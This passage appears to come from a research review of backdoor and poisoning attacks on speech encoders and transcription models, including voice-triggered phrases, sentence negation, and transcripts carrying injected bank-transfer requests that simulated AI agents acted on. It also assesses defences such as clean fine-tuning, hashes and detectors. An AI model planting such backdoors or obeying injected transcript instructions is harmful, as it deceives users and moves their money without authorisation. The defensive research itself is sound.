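Because a transcript that reads "I am hacked" is easy to notice, the researchers also trained Whisper-medium to transcribe Dench correctly except for adding or removing a "not". The trained model made this change in 35.0 percent of the clips where it was possible. Unmodified Whisper made the same change in 3.4 percent of them.

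The first training stage made a clear difference for the backdoor that reverses sentences, which succeeded only 12.6 percent of the time without it. To write a fixed phrase, the model only has to recognise the speaker, but to reverse a sentence, it also has to follow the words and find the right place for the change. This backdoor is harder to notice in a single transcript, but easier to find with a benchmark because it did more damage to ordinary transcription, with a word error rate of 19.7 percent on FLEURS.

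In another test, Whisper transcribed Dench's speech with an added request for a $5,000 bank transfer. AI agents that received the altered transcripts in a simulated bank made the transfer in about half to four fifths of cases, depending on the agent.

### Swapping layers between two backdoored models

The probe's 98 percent accuracy shows that the encoder's vectors contain the speaker's identity, but not that the backdoor uses this information. To test whether it does, the researchers compared two versions of Whisper-medium, one trained in both stages and one trained only in the second.

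The probe worked equally well on both models, but the target's identity was more prominent in the two-stage model. The researchers found the direction along which the last layer's vectors varied most. Whether the target was speaking accounted for 72 percent of the variation in that direction after two-stage training and less than 1 percent after one-stage training. In the two-stage model, the target's recordings formed a separate cluster, which emerged in the last third of the encoder's layers.

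They then swapped vectors between the models, a method known as activation patching. Suppose $L$ is the part of the encoder up to a chosen layer, $U$ is the rest of the encoder and $D$ is the decoder, with subscripts for the one-stage and two-stage models. For a recording $a$, the one-stage model normally computes the first expression below. The swap turns it into the second:

$$D_1(U_1(L_1(a))) \quad \longrightarrow \quad D_1(U_1(L_2(a)))$$

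Everything after the chosen layer still belongs to the one-stage model, but it now works on vectors from the two-stage model.

The researchers used 16 real recordings of Dench for which the two-stage model wrote the phrase and the one-stage model didn't. Putting the two-stage model's vectors into the one-stage model at a single late layer made it write the phrase for 12 of the 16. The reverse swap removed the two-stage model's backdoor when done at layer 7 or any later layer of the 24.

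This is good evidence that the two-stage backdoor depends on what the encoder computes and that the signal is strong enough to work by the late layers. The opposite swap suggests that the signal starts to build up earlier. If only the last few layers mattered, they should have recreated it from the one-stage model's vectors at layer 7.

The test doesn't show that the whole backdoor is in the encoder, though. The one-stage model had also learned to write "I am hacked" for Dench, and usually did, so its decoder could already produce the phrase and only needed a clearer signal that she was speaking. Putting the same vectors into an unmodified Whisper would show whether the encoder can trigger the phrase without a poisoned decoder. If it can't, someone who reuses only this encoder would get vectors that strongly mark one person's voice, but a cleanly trained head wouldn't be expected to respond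 to the mark.

### Retraining on clean speech

Fine-tuning on correctly transcribed speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely. The researchers tested this for two targets, Patel and Watts, with three sets of clean recordings. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning.

| Clean data | Whisper-medium: Patel | Whisper-medium: Watts | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B: Patel | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B: Watts |
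|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli | 2.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb without the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb with the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Whisper's starting success rates differ from those in the main results, which are 49.9 percent for Patel and 53.2 percent for Watts. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. It doesn't affect the conclusion, since success fell to 2.3 percent or less from either starting point.

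Fine-tuning on recordings of other people was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper, so the developer doesn't need to know who the target is. It may have worked because any speech dataset contains voices that partly resemble the target's, each with a correct transcript, so ordinary fine-tuning repeatedly trains the model against the backdoor.

The Qwen model kept much more of its backdoor. After fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, the average success rate fell only from about 46.5 to 32.5 percent. Fine-tuning on VoxCeleb recordings without the target speaker nearly removed the backdoor for Patel but left its success rate at 30.2 percent for Watts. Including the target's own voice removed it for both, but that helps only a developer who has recordings of the target. With one Qwen model and two speakers, it's impossible to tell whether the difference between Patel and Watts is due to their voices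 or to chance.

Software that disguises voices before transcription also made the attack much less successful, but an attacker who expects this defence can largely get around it.

The researchers consider clean fine-tuning the clearest defence and conclude that the attack mainly threatens people who use a downloaded checkpoint unchanged, as many Whisper users do. The retraining tests left out the strongest backdoors, which were those for Dench and those in Whisper-large and Parakeet.

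## Whether some encoders resist poisoning better than others

If some encoders were reliably harder to backdoor, a developer could reduce the risk just by choosing a different checkpoint. Two studies compared several encoders under the same attack, but they disagree. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, had the least success with WavLM. Fortier and colleagues describe wav2vec 2.0 as the most resistant encoder in their tests. These two are the only encoders that both studies used, and on emotion recognition their order reverses:

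| Study | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success on WavLM | Attack success on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, average of four datasets | Quiet synthetic speech | 60% | 63.4% | 78.2% |
| Fortier and colleagues, CREMA-D | Loud typewriter click | 7.5% | 93.7% | 74.1% |

The disagreement is larger than it appears in the table, because Huang and colleagues count clips that were already angry as successes. After the rough correction for this, their attack's success rate was about 20 points lower on WavLM than on wav2vec 2.0. The success rate of Fortier and colleagues' attack was about 20 points higher on WavLM.

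An explanation therefore has to account for a change of about 40 points. Whatever caused the reversal must affect one encoder much more than the other, because making both easier to backdoor by the same amount would not have changed their order.

### Could the reversal be chance?

The difference between wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM is probably too large to be explained by the choice of test clips. All sixteen of Huang and colleagues' success rates match whole numbers of clips, out of 75 for ANAD, 58 for CaFE, 72 for CASIA and 144 for the JL Corpus. If those are the test sizes, the attack succeeded on 277 of 349 clips with wav2vec 2.0 and on 224 with WavLM.

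Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Fine-tuning the same encoder twice on the same data produces two different models, because some choices in training are random. Huang and colleagues write that they ran each experiment three times and report the averages. But an average of three runs usually wouldn't correspond to a whole number of clips, and all sixteen of their figures do, so their table may show single runs. Fortier and colleagues don't mention repeated runs.

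Fortier and colleagues' results on ordinary recordings give a rough idea of the variation. Between the clean and the poisoned system, emotion accuracy rose by 3.0 points with WavLM, 2.1 with wav2vec 2.0 and 8.9 with Whisper, and fell by 6.5 with HuBERT. Suppose that poisoning itself had no effect on accuracy, so that all of these changes are chance. Each change then combines the variation of two runs, and the standard deviation of a single run is about

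$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{3.0^2 + 2.1^2 + 8.9^2 + 6.5^2}{2 \times 4}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

Two single runs would then typically differ by about 6 points. If attack success varies as much as accuracy does, the differences between Whisper (99.4 percent), HuBERT (97.9) and WavLM (93.7) on emotion are too small to rank them. Variation of this size cannot explain the 74.1 percent for wav2vec 2.0.

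However, attack success may vary more between runs than accuracy does. In *You Are the Trigger*, the attack success rate for Judi Dench's voice on Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 14 points across three runs. With that much variation, a 20-point gap between two single runs would not be unusual.

The consistency within each study is better evidence that the gaps are real. Fortier and colleagues trained separate systems for emotion, gender and age, and in all three the attack's success rate was at least 19 percentage points lower on wav2vec 2.0 than on WavLM. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded least often on WavLM on all four datasets. The reversal probably comes from differences between the experiments.

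### Size and trained layers

Huang and colleagues used the base versions of the encoders, and Fortier and colleagues used the large ones. This difference in size could explain why WavLM was easier to backdoor in Fortier's study, since the attack in *You Are the Trigger* worked better on larger versions of Whisper. It would not explain why the attack success rate on wav2vec 2.0 was slightly lower in Fortier's study.

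Size could still be responsible if it matters much more for WavLM. Neither study tests this, because each used only one size of each encoder. The base and large versions of an encoder can differ in the audio they were trained on, so a direct comparison would have to account for that.

The number of trained layers can't explain the order on its own, because each study trained the same number in WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It more plausibly explains the high attack success rates on Whisper. Fortier and colleagues trained all 24 layers of Whisper's encoder but only the top 15 of the others, so fine-tuning could store the backdoor in more of Whisper's weights.

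The component tests suggest that this advantage is small. Keeping WavLM's encoder clean and frozen, so that none of its layers could learn from the poisoned data, lowered attack success on emotion only from 93.7 to 91.0 percent. Training nine more layers would probably not have raised attack success much.

That test used only WavLM, though. In wav2vec 2.0, the nine frozen bottom layers might discard part of the click before it reaches the trainable layers. Training all 24 layers of wav2vec 2.0 on the same poisoned data would show whether its resistance depends on those frozen layers.

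### Did wav2vec 2.0 just learn less?

An encoder that learns little from fine-tuning may also learn little of the backdoor. On emotion recognition, the clean wav2vec 2.0 system reached only 44.6 percent accuracy, 13 points below the next lowest. Both studies used the same training settings for nearly every encoder, which may suit some better than others.

If this were the whole explanation, wav2vec 2.0 would resist the backdoor only on tasks that it performs poorly. Fortier and colleagues' results allow a check:

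| Task | Clean result: wav2vec 2.0 | Clean result: WavLM | Clean result: Whisper | Attack success: wav2vec 2.0 | Attack success: WavLM | Attack success: Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (accuracy) | 44.6% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Age (average error) | 6.9 years | 5.2 years | 6.0 years | 51.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Gender (accuracy) | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 75.4% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
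| Transcription (word error rate) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 93.9% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

The results for emotion and age are consistent with weak learning as the explanation, but the result for gender is not. The wav2vec 2.0 system recognised gender as well as any other system, yet the attack's success rate on it was about 20 percentage points lower. Weak learning may contribute to the result for emotion, but it can't explain the results across all tasks.

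The number of clicks could explain the results in all four tasks. The attack was less successful on wav2vec 2.0 in the three tasks where the recording contained a single click. In transcription, where the click repeated throughout, wav2vec 2.0 was about as vulnerable as Whisper. Perhaps a single short sound changes wav2vec 2.0's vectors less than WavLM's, and repeating the sound compensates for the smaller effect.

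This is a guess from four results, and the transcription attack also used a different dataset and poisoning rate. But it would be easy to test by repeating the click in the emotion attack on wav2vec 2.0. In Fortier and colleagues' test, repetition lowered attack success on emotion by about 10 percent, so a rise with wav2vec 2.0 would be informative.

The rest of the system also differed between the studies. Huang and colleagues attached a two-layer classifier to each encoder. Fortier and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, and the connector may have worked less well with wav2vec 2.0's vectors, which could reduce both the system's accuracy on emotion and the click's influence on its answers.

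### Noisy pretraining and lopsided labels

WavLM's pretraining on noisy mixtures might explain both rankings, since it could help the encoder discount a quiet snippet of synthetic speech but not a click as loud as the speaker.

The evidence for this is thin, since UniSpeech-SAT's similar training did not protect it.

Fortier and colleagues' tests with a clean, frozen WavLM also show that a system can remain vulnerable even when its encoder has almost no response to a sound. Pretraining on noise can reduce the sound's trace in the encoder's output, but fine-tuning on false labels strongly rewards the rest of the system for detecting it.

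WavLM's low success rates might instead come from the lopsided labels in Huang and colleagues' training data. With the ten emotions the researchers list for the JL Corpus, a poisoning rate of 60 percent means that about 64 percent of the clips are labeled "angry". A model trained on such data will tend to predict "angry" when a clip is hard to classify, and every such prediction on a triggered clip counts as a success. An encoder that separates emotions well would lead to fewer of these predictions, so its attack success rate would be lower even if it learned the backdoor just as thoroughly.

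The results for data2vec on the JL Corpus fit this account, since it lost the most clean accuracy there and had the highest attack success. A decisive test would measure how often each poisoned model answers "angry" to clips without the snippet. Huang and colleagues report clean accuracy, which does not separate wrong "angry" answers from other errors.

Fortier and colleagues used a lower poisoning rate, so this effect would be much weaker in their results. They altered about 6 percent of the emotion clips, which would raise the share labelled "angry" from about 17 to 23 percent. Their ranking is therefore probably the better guide to how readily each encoder learns a trigger, although it covers only one dataset for each task.

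### Poisoning rates and numbers of clips

The gap between 60 and 7.5 percent looks enormous, but the datasets differ in size, so the numbers of altered clips are much closer. Each row below shows an attack on a different system:

| Attack | Clips altered | Share of training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car horn after speech, Whisper Tiny | 34 | 2% | About 90% |
| Typewriter click, emotion recognition on CREMA-D | About 370 | About 6% | 74–99% |
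| Six triggers, four keyword spotters | 300–600 | About 0.5–2% | 92–99% |
| Synthetic speech, emotion recognition on CaFE | At most 560 | 60% | 62–88% |

The car horn results come from Bartolini and colleagues, and the keyword spotter results come from *Pmeta-TLA*. The figure of 370 for CREMA-D is an estimate based on the dataset's size and how Fortier and colleagues selected clips.

Neither the number of poisoned clips nor their share of the data predicts success across these attacks. Bartolini and colleagues needed only 34 clips, perhaps because their trigger stood apart from the speech and only had to add words. Huang and colleagues altered far more clips and a far larger share of the data, but had less success.

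*Pmeta-TLA* argues for comparing numbers of clips instead of rates, because rates are usually tiny and depend on the size of the dataset. The paper describes its own dataset as 65,000 recordings of ten keywords, taken from a collection of 105,829 recordings of 35 keywords, but ten average keywords would have only about 30,000 recordings. Depending on which figure is right, the same 300 altered clips are about 0.5 or 1 percent of the data.

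The number of poisoned clips is a fairer basis for comparing networks trained on the same dataset, but 300 clips might not work as well in a dataset a hundred times larger. In every experiment here that varied the amount of poison, the researchers kept the size of the dataset roughly fixed, so the number of poisoned clips and the poisoning rate rose together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to keep the same 300 poisoned clips and add more and more clean ones.

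Developers who combine a suspect dataset with recordings they trust lower the poisoning rate but not the number of poisoned clips. This dilutes the backdoor if its success depends on the rate, but offers little protection if it depends on the number.

### Four keyword spotters and six triggers

*Pmeta-TLA* also allows a comparison of triggers and networks on the same data. It attacks four networks for recognising spoken keywords, two of which the researchers adapted from speaker recognition. These aren't general speech encoders like WavLM, but the paper tests several triggers on every network, which the studies of encoders don't do.

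For each combination of network and attack, the paper reports how many altered clips were used when the attack reached its best success rate. This number varied more with the trigger than with the network. Averaged over six single-trigger attacks, it ranged from 400 for ERes2Net, the easiest network to backdoor, to 483 for CAM++, the hardest. Averaged over the four networks, it ranged from 350 when the trigger was a converted voice to 550 when it was a short burst of noise.

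The differences between networks may not be reliable. Two of the paper's tables appear to include the same attack on CAM++, with 450 altered clips in one and 400 in the other. This difference of 50 clips is larger than the average gap between neighbouring networks in the ranking.

These results make it more plausible that a difference in triggers could reverse the ranking of two encoders. They don't show a clear reversal, since for all six triggers CAM++ needed the most clips or tied for the most.

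### Two larger comparisons with matching decimals

Two 2024 papers by Mengara cover more pretrained models than any of these studies, but they can't be used to rank the models because both report a 100 percent attack success rate for every model. *A Backdoor Approach with Inverted Labels Using Dirty Label-Flipping Attacks* used the sound of clapping as a trigger on eight models, including WavLM, HuBERT, data2vec and UniSpeech-SAT. The task was to identify the 630 speakers in TIMIT. *Trading Devil* tested seven models, including Whisper and HuBERT, on a collection of 1,000 music clips in ten genres.

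If the attack succeeds 100 percent of the time on every model, it is too strong to show which models are more resistant. A useful comparison would have required lowering the poisoning rate until the success rates differed.

The amount of poison is also hard to establish. For TIMIT, the paper gives a rate of 1 percent for its tests on smaller networks and describes the conditions for the pretrained models as the same, which would mean altering 63 of the 6,300 recordings. But the method as described alters only recordings with one chosen label, and each speaker in TIMIT has ten recordings, so it could alter at most ten. For the music clips, the stated rate of less than 1 percent means fewer than ten altered clips.

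The accuracies on ordinary recordings raise a more serious doubt. These are the first seven rows of the TIMIT table beside the seven rows of the music table, in their original order:

| Model, speaker identification | Clean accuracy | Model, music genres | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-BERT | 95.63% | HuBERT Large | 97.63% |
| WavLM | 97.06% | Whisper-large-v3 | 93.06% |
| UniSpeech | 99.81% | UniSpeech | 85.81% |
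| SEW | 97.06% | w2v-BERT 2.0 | 94.06% |
| MMS | 97.31% | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR-53 | 99.31% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 99.12% | DistilHuBERT | 93.12% |
| data2vec | 98.12% | data2vec | 95.12% |

The digits after the decimal point are the same in all seven rows, although the datasets, the tasks and most of the models differ. Independent measurements would almost never match like this. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in preparing the tables, but neither table is usable as evidence about any encoder until someone repeats the experiments.

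### An experiment that could settle the order

A fairly small experiment could show why WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 switched order. Researchers would fine-tune the base and large versions of both encoders on one emotion dataset, once with the typewriter click and once with the quiet synthetic speech, for eight combinations in total. In each, they would alter the same clips, train the same layers, use the same classifier and test on speakers absent from the training data.

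Researchers comparing encoders should first find training settings that work well for each one on clean data, so that none is at an unfair disadvantage. They should count attack successes only on clips that don't already have the target label, and report how often each model gives that label without the trigger and how often a clean model gives it with the trigger.

Each combination needs several training runs. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs $n$ is

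$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many runs per encoder, the experiment would detect a true difference of that size about 80 percent of the time. If attack success varies by 14 points, as it did for Dench's voice on Whisper-medium, detecting a 20-point gap takes about eight runs per combination, or 64 in total. Bartolini and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper Tiny 500 times, so the number is manageable, though each run with a large encoder would take much longer. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about eleven runs per combination even if the variation were only 4.1 points.

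If the ranking of the two encoders changes with the trigger, a developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't use the ranking to choose a checkpoint. If it changes with model size, results for a base model don't carry over to the large one. If one encoder is more resistant in all eight combinations, the most likely remaining causes of the reversal are the poisoning rate and the components attached to the encoder, which the researchers could vary next.

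Testing the explanation based on pretraining would take more work. It would require pretraining two copies of WavLM that differ only in whether their pretraining audio included added noise and voices, then running the same attacks on both at several trigger volumes.

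## What clean fine-tuning and other checks do for a user of a public checkpoint

Fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint on clean recordings removes some backdoors but not others. It almost entirely removed the "I am hacked" backdoor from Whisper-medium. When Fortier and colleagues put a poisoned WavLM encoder into a speech language model and trained the other parts on clean data, the backdoor did not work on three of four tasks. But systems built on the HuBERT and WavLM checkpoints that Yun and colleagues poisoned still failed when a siren sounded, even though they had learned their tasks from clean data.

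| Poisoned model and task | Weights trained on clean data | Clean data | Effect of the trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM in a speech language model, transcription | Connector and adapters | About 360 hours | 0% attack success |
| The same, gender and age | Connector and adapters | VoxCeleb2 | Attack failed, no rates given |
| The same, emotion | Connector and adapters | About 6,000 short clips | 63.5% attack success |
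| The same, emotion, with the encoder retrained as well | Top 15 layers or whole encoder | IEMOCAP | 11–14% on IEMOCAP, about the level of a clean system |
| HuBERT, eight tasks | Head and layer weights | About 426 hours for translation, other amounts for other tasks | Large losses on all eight |
| HuBERT and WavLM, transcription | Transformer and output layer | 10 hours | 98.4% and 98.7% word error rate |
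| HuBERT, transcription, much longer training | Encoder and output layer | 80 hours or more | Word error rate below 20% |
| Whisper-medium, one person's voice | Not stated | Three datasets, hours not stated | 0–2.3% attack success |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, one person's voice | Not stated | The same three datasets | 0–45.7% attack success |

The last column mixes word error rate and attack success, so the zeros and the 98.4 percent can't be compared directly. Any damage to a transcript raises the word error rate, but only the attacker's exact phrase counts as attack success.

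### Frozen encoders and retrained ones

An obvious explanation is that nothing can repair an encoder whose weights never change. This accounts for HuBERT's eight tasks, where the encoder stayed frozen. It doesn't account for the rest of the table:

| | Backdoor stopped working | Backdoor kept working |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | WavLM: transcription, gender, age | WavLM: emotion. HuBERT: eight tasks |
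| Encoder retrained | HuBERT: transcription with 80 hours or more. WavLM: emotion, on IEMOCAP | HuBERT and WavLM: transcription with 10 hours |

An encoder can remain almost completely compromised after retraining on clean data, and a poisoned encoder may do no measurable harm even if its weights are left unchanged. Users therefore can infer very little about the risk from clean fine-tuning unless they also know the type of backdoor and how long the training lasted.

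### Adding a mark and erasing the speech

The two attacks on encoders change the vectors in different ways. Write $E(x)$ for the vectors of an ordinary recording, $E(x_\tau)$ for the vectors of the same recording with the trigger, and $h$ for whatever the user trains on top. Yun and colleagues trained the encoder so that $E(x_\tau)$ is close to one fixed vector $v$ for every recording. It follows that

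$$h(E(x_\tau)) \approx h(v)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, so for every possible $h$ the answer no longer depends on what anyone said. Training the head on more clean data can't help, because the vectors no longer contain the words. In practice the collapse is incomplete, which is why the poisoned HuBERT still did a little better than guessing on emotion.

The typewriter click in Fortier and colleagues' experiments seems to add a mark to the vectors and leave the speech readable. The mark is harmful only if a later component has learned to respond to it, and nothing in clean speech would teach a connector to do so. Clean training can therefore be enough to protect against a backdoor that adds a mark, even though it is useless against one that erases the speech.

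It is tempting to say that the siren backdoor was built to survive fine-tuning, but that is only half right. Its design makes it independent of the user's task. Nothing in the training objective rehearses what a user might later do to the encoder's weights, so its survival through ten hours of transcription training was a by-product. The likely reason is the user's own loss, which is a sum over clean recordings:

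$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \text{loss}\big(h(E(x)),\, y\big)$$

The fine-tuning data contains no sirens, so no term in the loss involves $E(x_\tau)$. Fine-tuning changes the response to a siren only as a side effect, because the same weights also process ordinary speech. A short round of training moves those weights a little, and the much longer 80-hour version moves them further.

When the trigger is a voice, clean data does contain something like it. In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoor in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B weakened more when the clean data was closer to the trigger. For both target speakers, attack success fell least after training on VoxPopuli, further after training on other people from VoxCeleb (the family of datasets that supplied the targets' recordings), and to zero when the clean data included the target. These results cover only two speakers, which is a small sample.

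If similarity to the trigger is the deciding factor, a user could mix sirens, barks, horns and keyboard noise into their clean recordings and keep the correct labels. Training would then directly penalise the model for errors caused by such sounds. This takes little effort, and developers often add noise to training data for other reasons, but none of these studies tested it as a defence. It would not help with a frozen encoder that erases the speech.

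### Targets that clean labels contradict

Fortier and colleagues' explanation was that clean training removes a backdoor when the attacker's target label clashes strongly with the true label, and "angry" often doesn't.

This may well explain why emotion differed from the other tasks in their system, but it doesn't fit other systems as well. "I am hacked" conflicts with nearly every transcript, and clean training removed it from Whisper-medium, which fits the hypothesis. The same phrase conflicts just as strongly in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, yet it mostly survived clean training on VoxPopuli. A transcript with 98 percent of its words wrong conflicts almost completely with the correct one, but that backdoor also remained after training on ten hours of correct transcripts.

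However, a clash affects training directly only if the clean data contains the triggers. Without clicks or sirens in that data, the model never gives the attacker's answer during training, so no label corrects it. Any clash then has to act indirectly, through recordings that resemble the triggered ones.

### With ten labelled hours

Fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech with the usual recipe gives a user no real protection against a checkpoint like the poisoned HuBERT, so where the checkpoint came from matters most. Updating the Transformer during fine-tuning was no safer than freezing it.

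The simplest choice is to start from the original publisher's checkpoint rather than a stranger's improved version. This usually reduces accuracy only a little for English, where wav2vec 2.0 did well with far less than ten hours of transcribed speech. The reduction is larger for a language with little data, because the stranger may have trained the improved version on recordings in that language that the user doesn't have.

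A user who needs such a version could first retrain it for a long time on speech from another dataset, such as 80 hours or more of LibriSpeech, and then train it on their own ten hours. The English speech might damage the language skills they wanted, so they would have to compare accuracy before and after. Yun and colleagues tested long training only on the system's final task.

Users with emotion labels are worse off because most have far less than ten hours of labeled speech. In the one encouraging result, retraining on a different emotion dataset reduced the click's effect to the level of a clean system. Further training on the original dataset gave contradictory results.

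### With a hundred labelled hours

A hundred hours is enough for long fine-tuning of the encoder, but some of the backdoor may remain, so the user should measure what is left. They can add everyday sounds to held-out recordings and run the same test on a system built from the original encoder. On the clean HuBERT, the siren lowered the score by 3 points. If a sound lowers the suspect model's score by 20 points and its clean counterpart's by only 3, the suspect model has a problem, whatever the cause. This test would probably miss a trigger made of two sounds in a fixed order.

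Long training with the standard recipes also leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, and Wei and colleagues hid their aliasing backdoor in those layers. If someone fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with the standard recipe, the convolutional weights should therefore be identical to the original's, which a user can check with a short script. Differences can have innocent causes, such as rounding to a smaller number format or a developer choosing to train those layers, but they are still worth asking about. A user can also copy the original layers back in and see whether accuracy holds. The comparison can't detect backdoors in the Transformer, because honest fine-tuning changes those weights too.

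### Hashes, signatures and file formats

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number. If the original publisher lists the hash of its HuBERT file, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and check whether the two match. This would detect a poisoned HuBERT that an attacker uploaded under the original's name.

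A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file.

Neither check tests what the weights do. The attacker in Yun and colleagues' scenario publishes an altered encoder openly and could add a valid signature. *You Are the Trigger* considers a malicious insider or a compromised model provider, whose files might carry the signature of a respected company. An honest developer who fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset would also sign the result in good faith. A signature does give users someone to hold responsible, and a way to identify every copy of a file once somebody finds a problem with it.

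Safer file formats guard against malicious code in the checkpoint file, which is a different danger from a backdoor in the model. Many older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as data, and that code can run as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker could use this to steal passwords without changing the speech model. The newer safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, so it can't carry such code. Repositories such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, also scan uploads for malware and for suspicious instructions in pickle files.

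Malware scans and conversion to safetensors protect the computer, but they don't check the weights for a backdoor. A poisoned HuBERT has the same layers, number of weights and file size as a clean one. It would pass the scan and convert without errors, and the siren would still trigger the backdoor.

Some popular speech checkpoints may not yet be available in the safer safetensors format. The security company Endor Labs lists the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and a large HuBERT in its catalogue with a PyTorch tag but no safetensors tag. Tags can be out of date, so checking a model's list of files is more reliable.

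### Whose checkpoints people download

Advice to use the original publisher's file matters because many downloads are of fine-tuned derivatives instead. aiappdex's *automatic speech recognition* list, which copies public registry data, shows about 1.24 million downloads for a well-known English version of wav2vec 2.0 and 1.55 million for a Polish version of its multilingual relative. On Hugging Face, a Hindi version of wav2vec 2.0 from an individual's account showed 192,000. The listings give no period for these counts, so they are useful mainly for comparison. They show that a fine-tuned derivative can be as popular as the well-known English version.

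Most derivatives have far fewer downloads. The site's listing showed about 3,000 for a Russian version of Whisper-large-v3 and 41 for a wav2vec 2.0 version in Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads, and no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. A blog post attributes 80.22 percent of all downloads to the 50 most downloaded publishers.

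Hardly anyone uses the great majority of public checkpoints, and an attacker's new checkpoint would probably be among them, which makes it harder to reach victims. The exception is a checkpoint that fills a gap, such as one for a language the large companies neglect. Its users would have few alternatives, and often little labelled data for long retraining.

A high download count is also poor evidence that a model is safe. AI World notes that one person may download a model many times, sometimes deliberately to raise its count. Even accurate counts mostly reflect people who ran the model on ordinary recordings, which don't trigger a backdoor.

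### Clean benchmark scores

The siren backdoor left HuBERT's word error rate on ordinary speech unchanged. Real sirens in the test data would hardly help. If one recording in a thousand contained a siren that set off the backdoor, its word error rate would be 84 points higher than a clean model's on the same recording, and the average over the whole benchmark would rise by

$$\frac{98.4 - 14.4}{1000} = 0.084 \text{ points}$$

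Planting a backdoor sometimes has side effects that show up on benchmarks. It made HuBERT worse at speaker identification and doubled Whisper-medium's error rate on FLEURS. A user who compares a suspect checkpoint with its original on several tasks and datasets has a fair chance of noticing such effects. A good result doesn't rule out a backdoor, however, since the one in Parakeet did little damage to ordinary transcription.

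### Looking for a backdoor in an encoder

Many backdoor detectors are built for classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class that stands out, as *GDBack* (2026) explains. An encoder outputs vectors, so it has no classes to check. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) makes this point about image encoders, where an attacker can choose the vector of any image as the target.

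Yun and colleagues rejected several image and text defences for similar reasons. Their judgement may be too pessimistic once a user has added a head $h$ to the encoder. If every recording with a siren gave exactly the vector $v$, a keyword spotter would assign them all the same keyword, $h(v)$, and the untargeted backdoor would look like a targeted one. Neural Cleanse might then detect it. The vectors aren't all identical, so this would need testing.

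Detectors made for encoders do exist for images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, rely on the fact that a trigger tends to dominate the encoder's output. Their method takes one image at a time:

1. Divide the image into 256 patches and cover them one after another in random order.
2. Pass each partly covered version through the suspect encoder and record its vector.
3. Measure how far apart the first five vectors are, and use a multiple of that distance as the radius for grouping the whole sequence.
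4. Flag the image if the vectors form more than one group.

Masking more patches of an ordinary image changes the encoder's output vector gradually. If the image contains a trigger, the vector hardly changes until the masked patches cover enough of the trigger, and then it changes abruptly, because the encoder responds only to the trigger.

Across five attacks, the method caught between 82.75 and 97 percent of the triggered images, but it also flagged between 17 and 28 percent of the clean ones. Because triggers are rare in practice, most of the images it flags would be clean. For the attack with the fewest false alarms, the detection rate was 95.78 percent and the false-positive rate was 17.38 percent. If 100 of 100,000 images contained a trigger, the detector would catch about 96 of them and raise more than 17,000 false alarms, roughly 180 for every trigger caught. *BackdoorIDS* reports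 that a different setting brings false alarms close to zero but catches fewer triggers.

The idea might carry over to sound. Yun and colleagues found that dropping 40 percent of the frames left the siren backdoor fully effective. That result counts against frame dropping as a defence, but this detector is designed to detect vectors that hardly change when large parts of the recording are removed.

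*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder with others that the user trusts. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, so if the suspect encoder differs from the others on one image, that may be a sign of tampering. A small network learns from clean images how the suspect encoder's vector for an image normally relates to the trusted encoders' vectors. It gives a high score, called the energy, when the vectors don't fit that relationship.

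The paper includes a guarantee. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the average energy of vectors that come from different images and that of vectors from the same image, and let $\kappa$ measure how widely the energies scatter. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the probability of each kind of mistake is at most

$$e^{-\gamma^2 / 8\kappa^2}$$

The bound is 13.5 percent if the gap is four times $\kappa$, and 0.03 percent if it is eight times $\kappa$. But the proof covers vectors paired at random from different images. An attacker chooses the backdoored vector, and only experiments can determine whether it looks as out of place as a randomly paired one.

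Trusted speech encoders are easy to find, so a user could compare a suspect HuBERT checkpoint with the original WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. If the trigger were a siren, adding it to different recordings would make the suspect's vectors similar to one another, while the trusted encoders' vectors would still differ between recordings. A user with two trusted encoders could use one of those instead. The comparison is more useful when the suspect checkpoint can do something the trusted ones can't, though that ability would itself cause some disagreement between the encoders.

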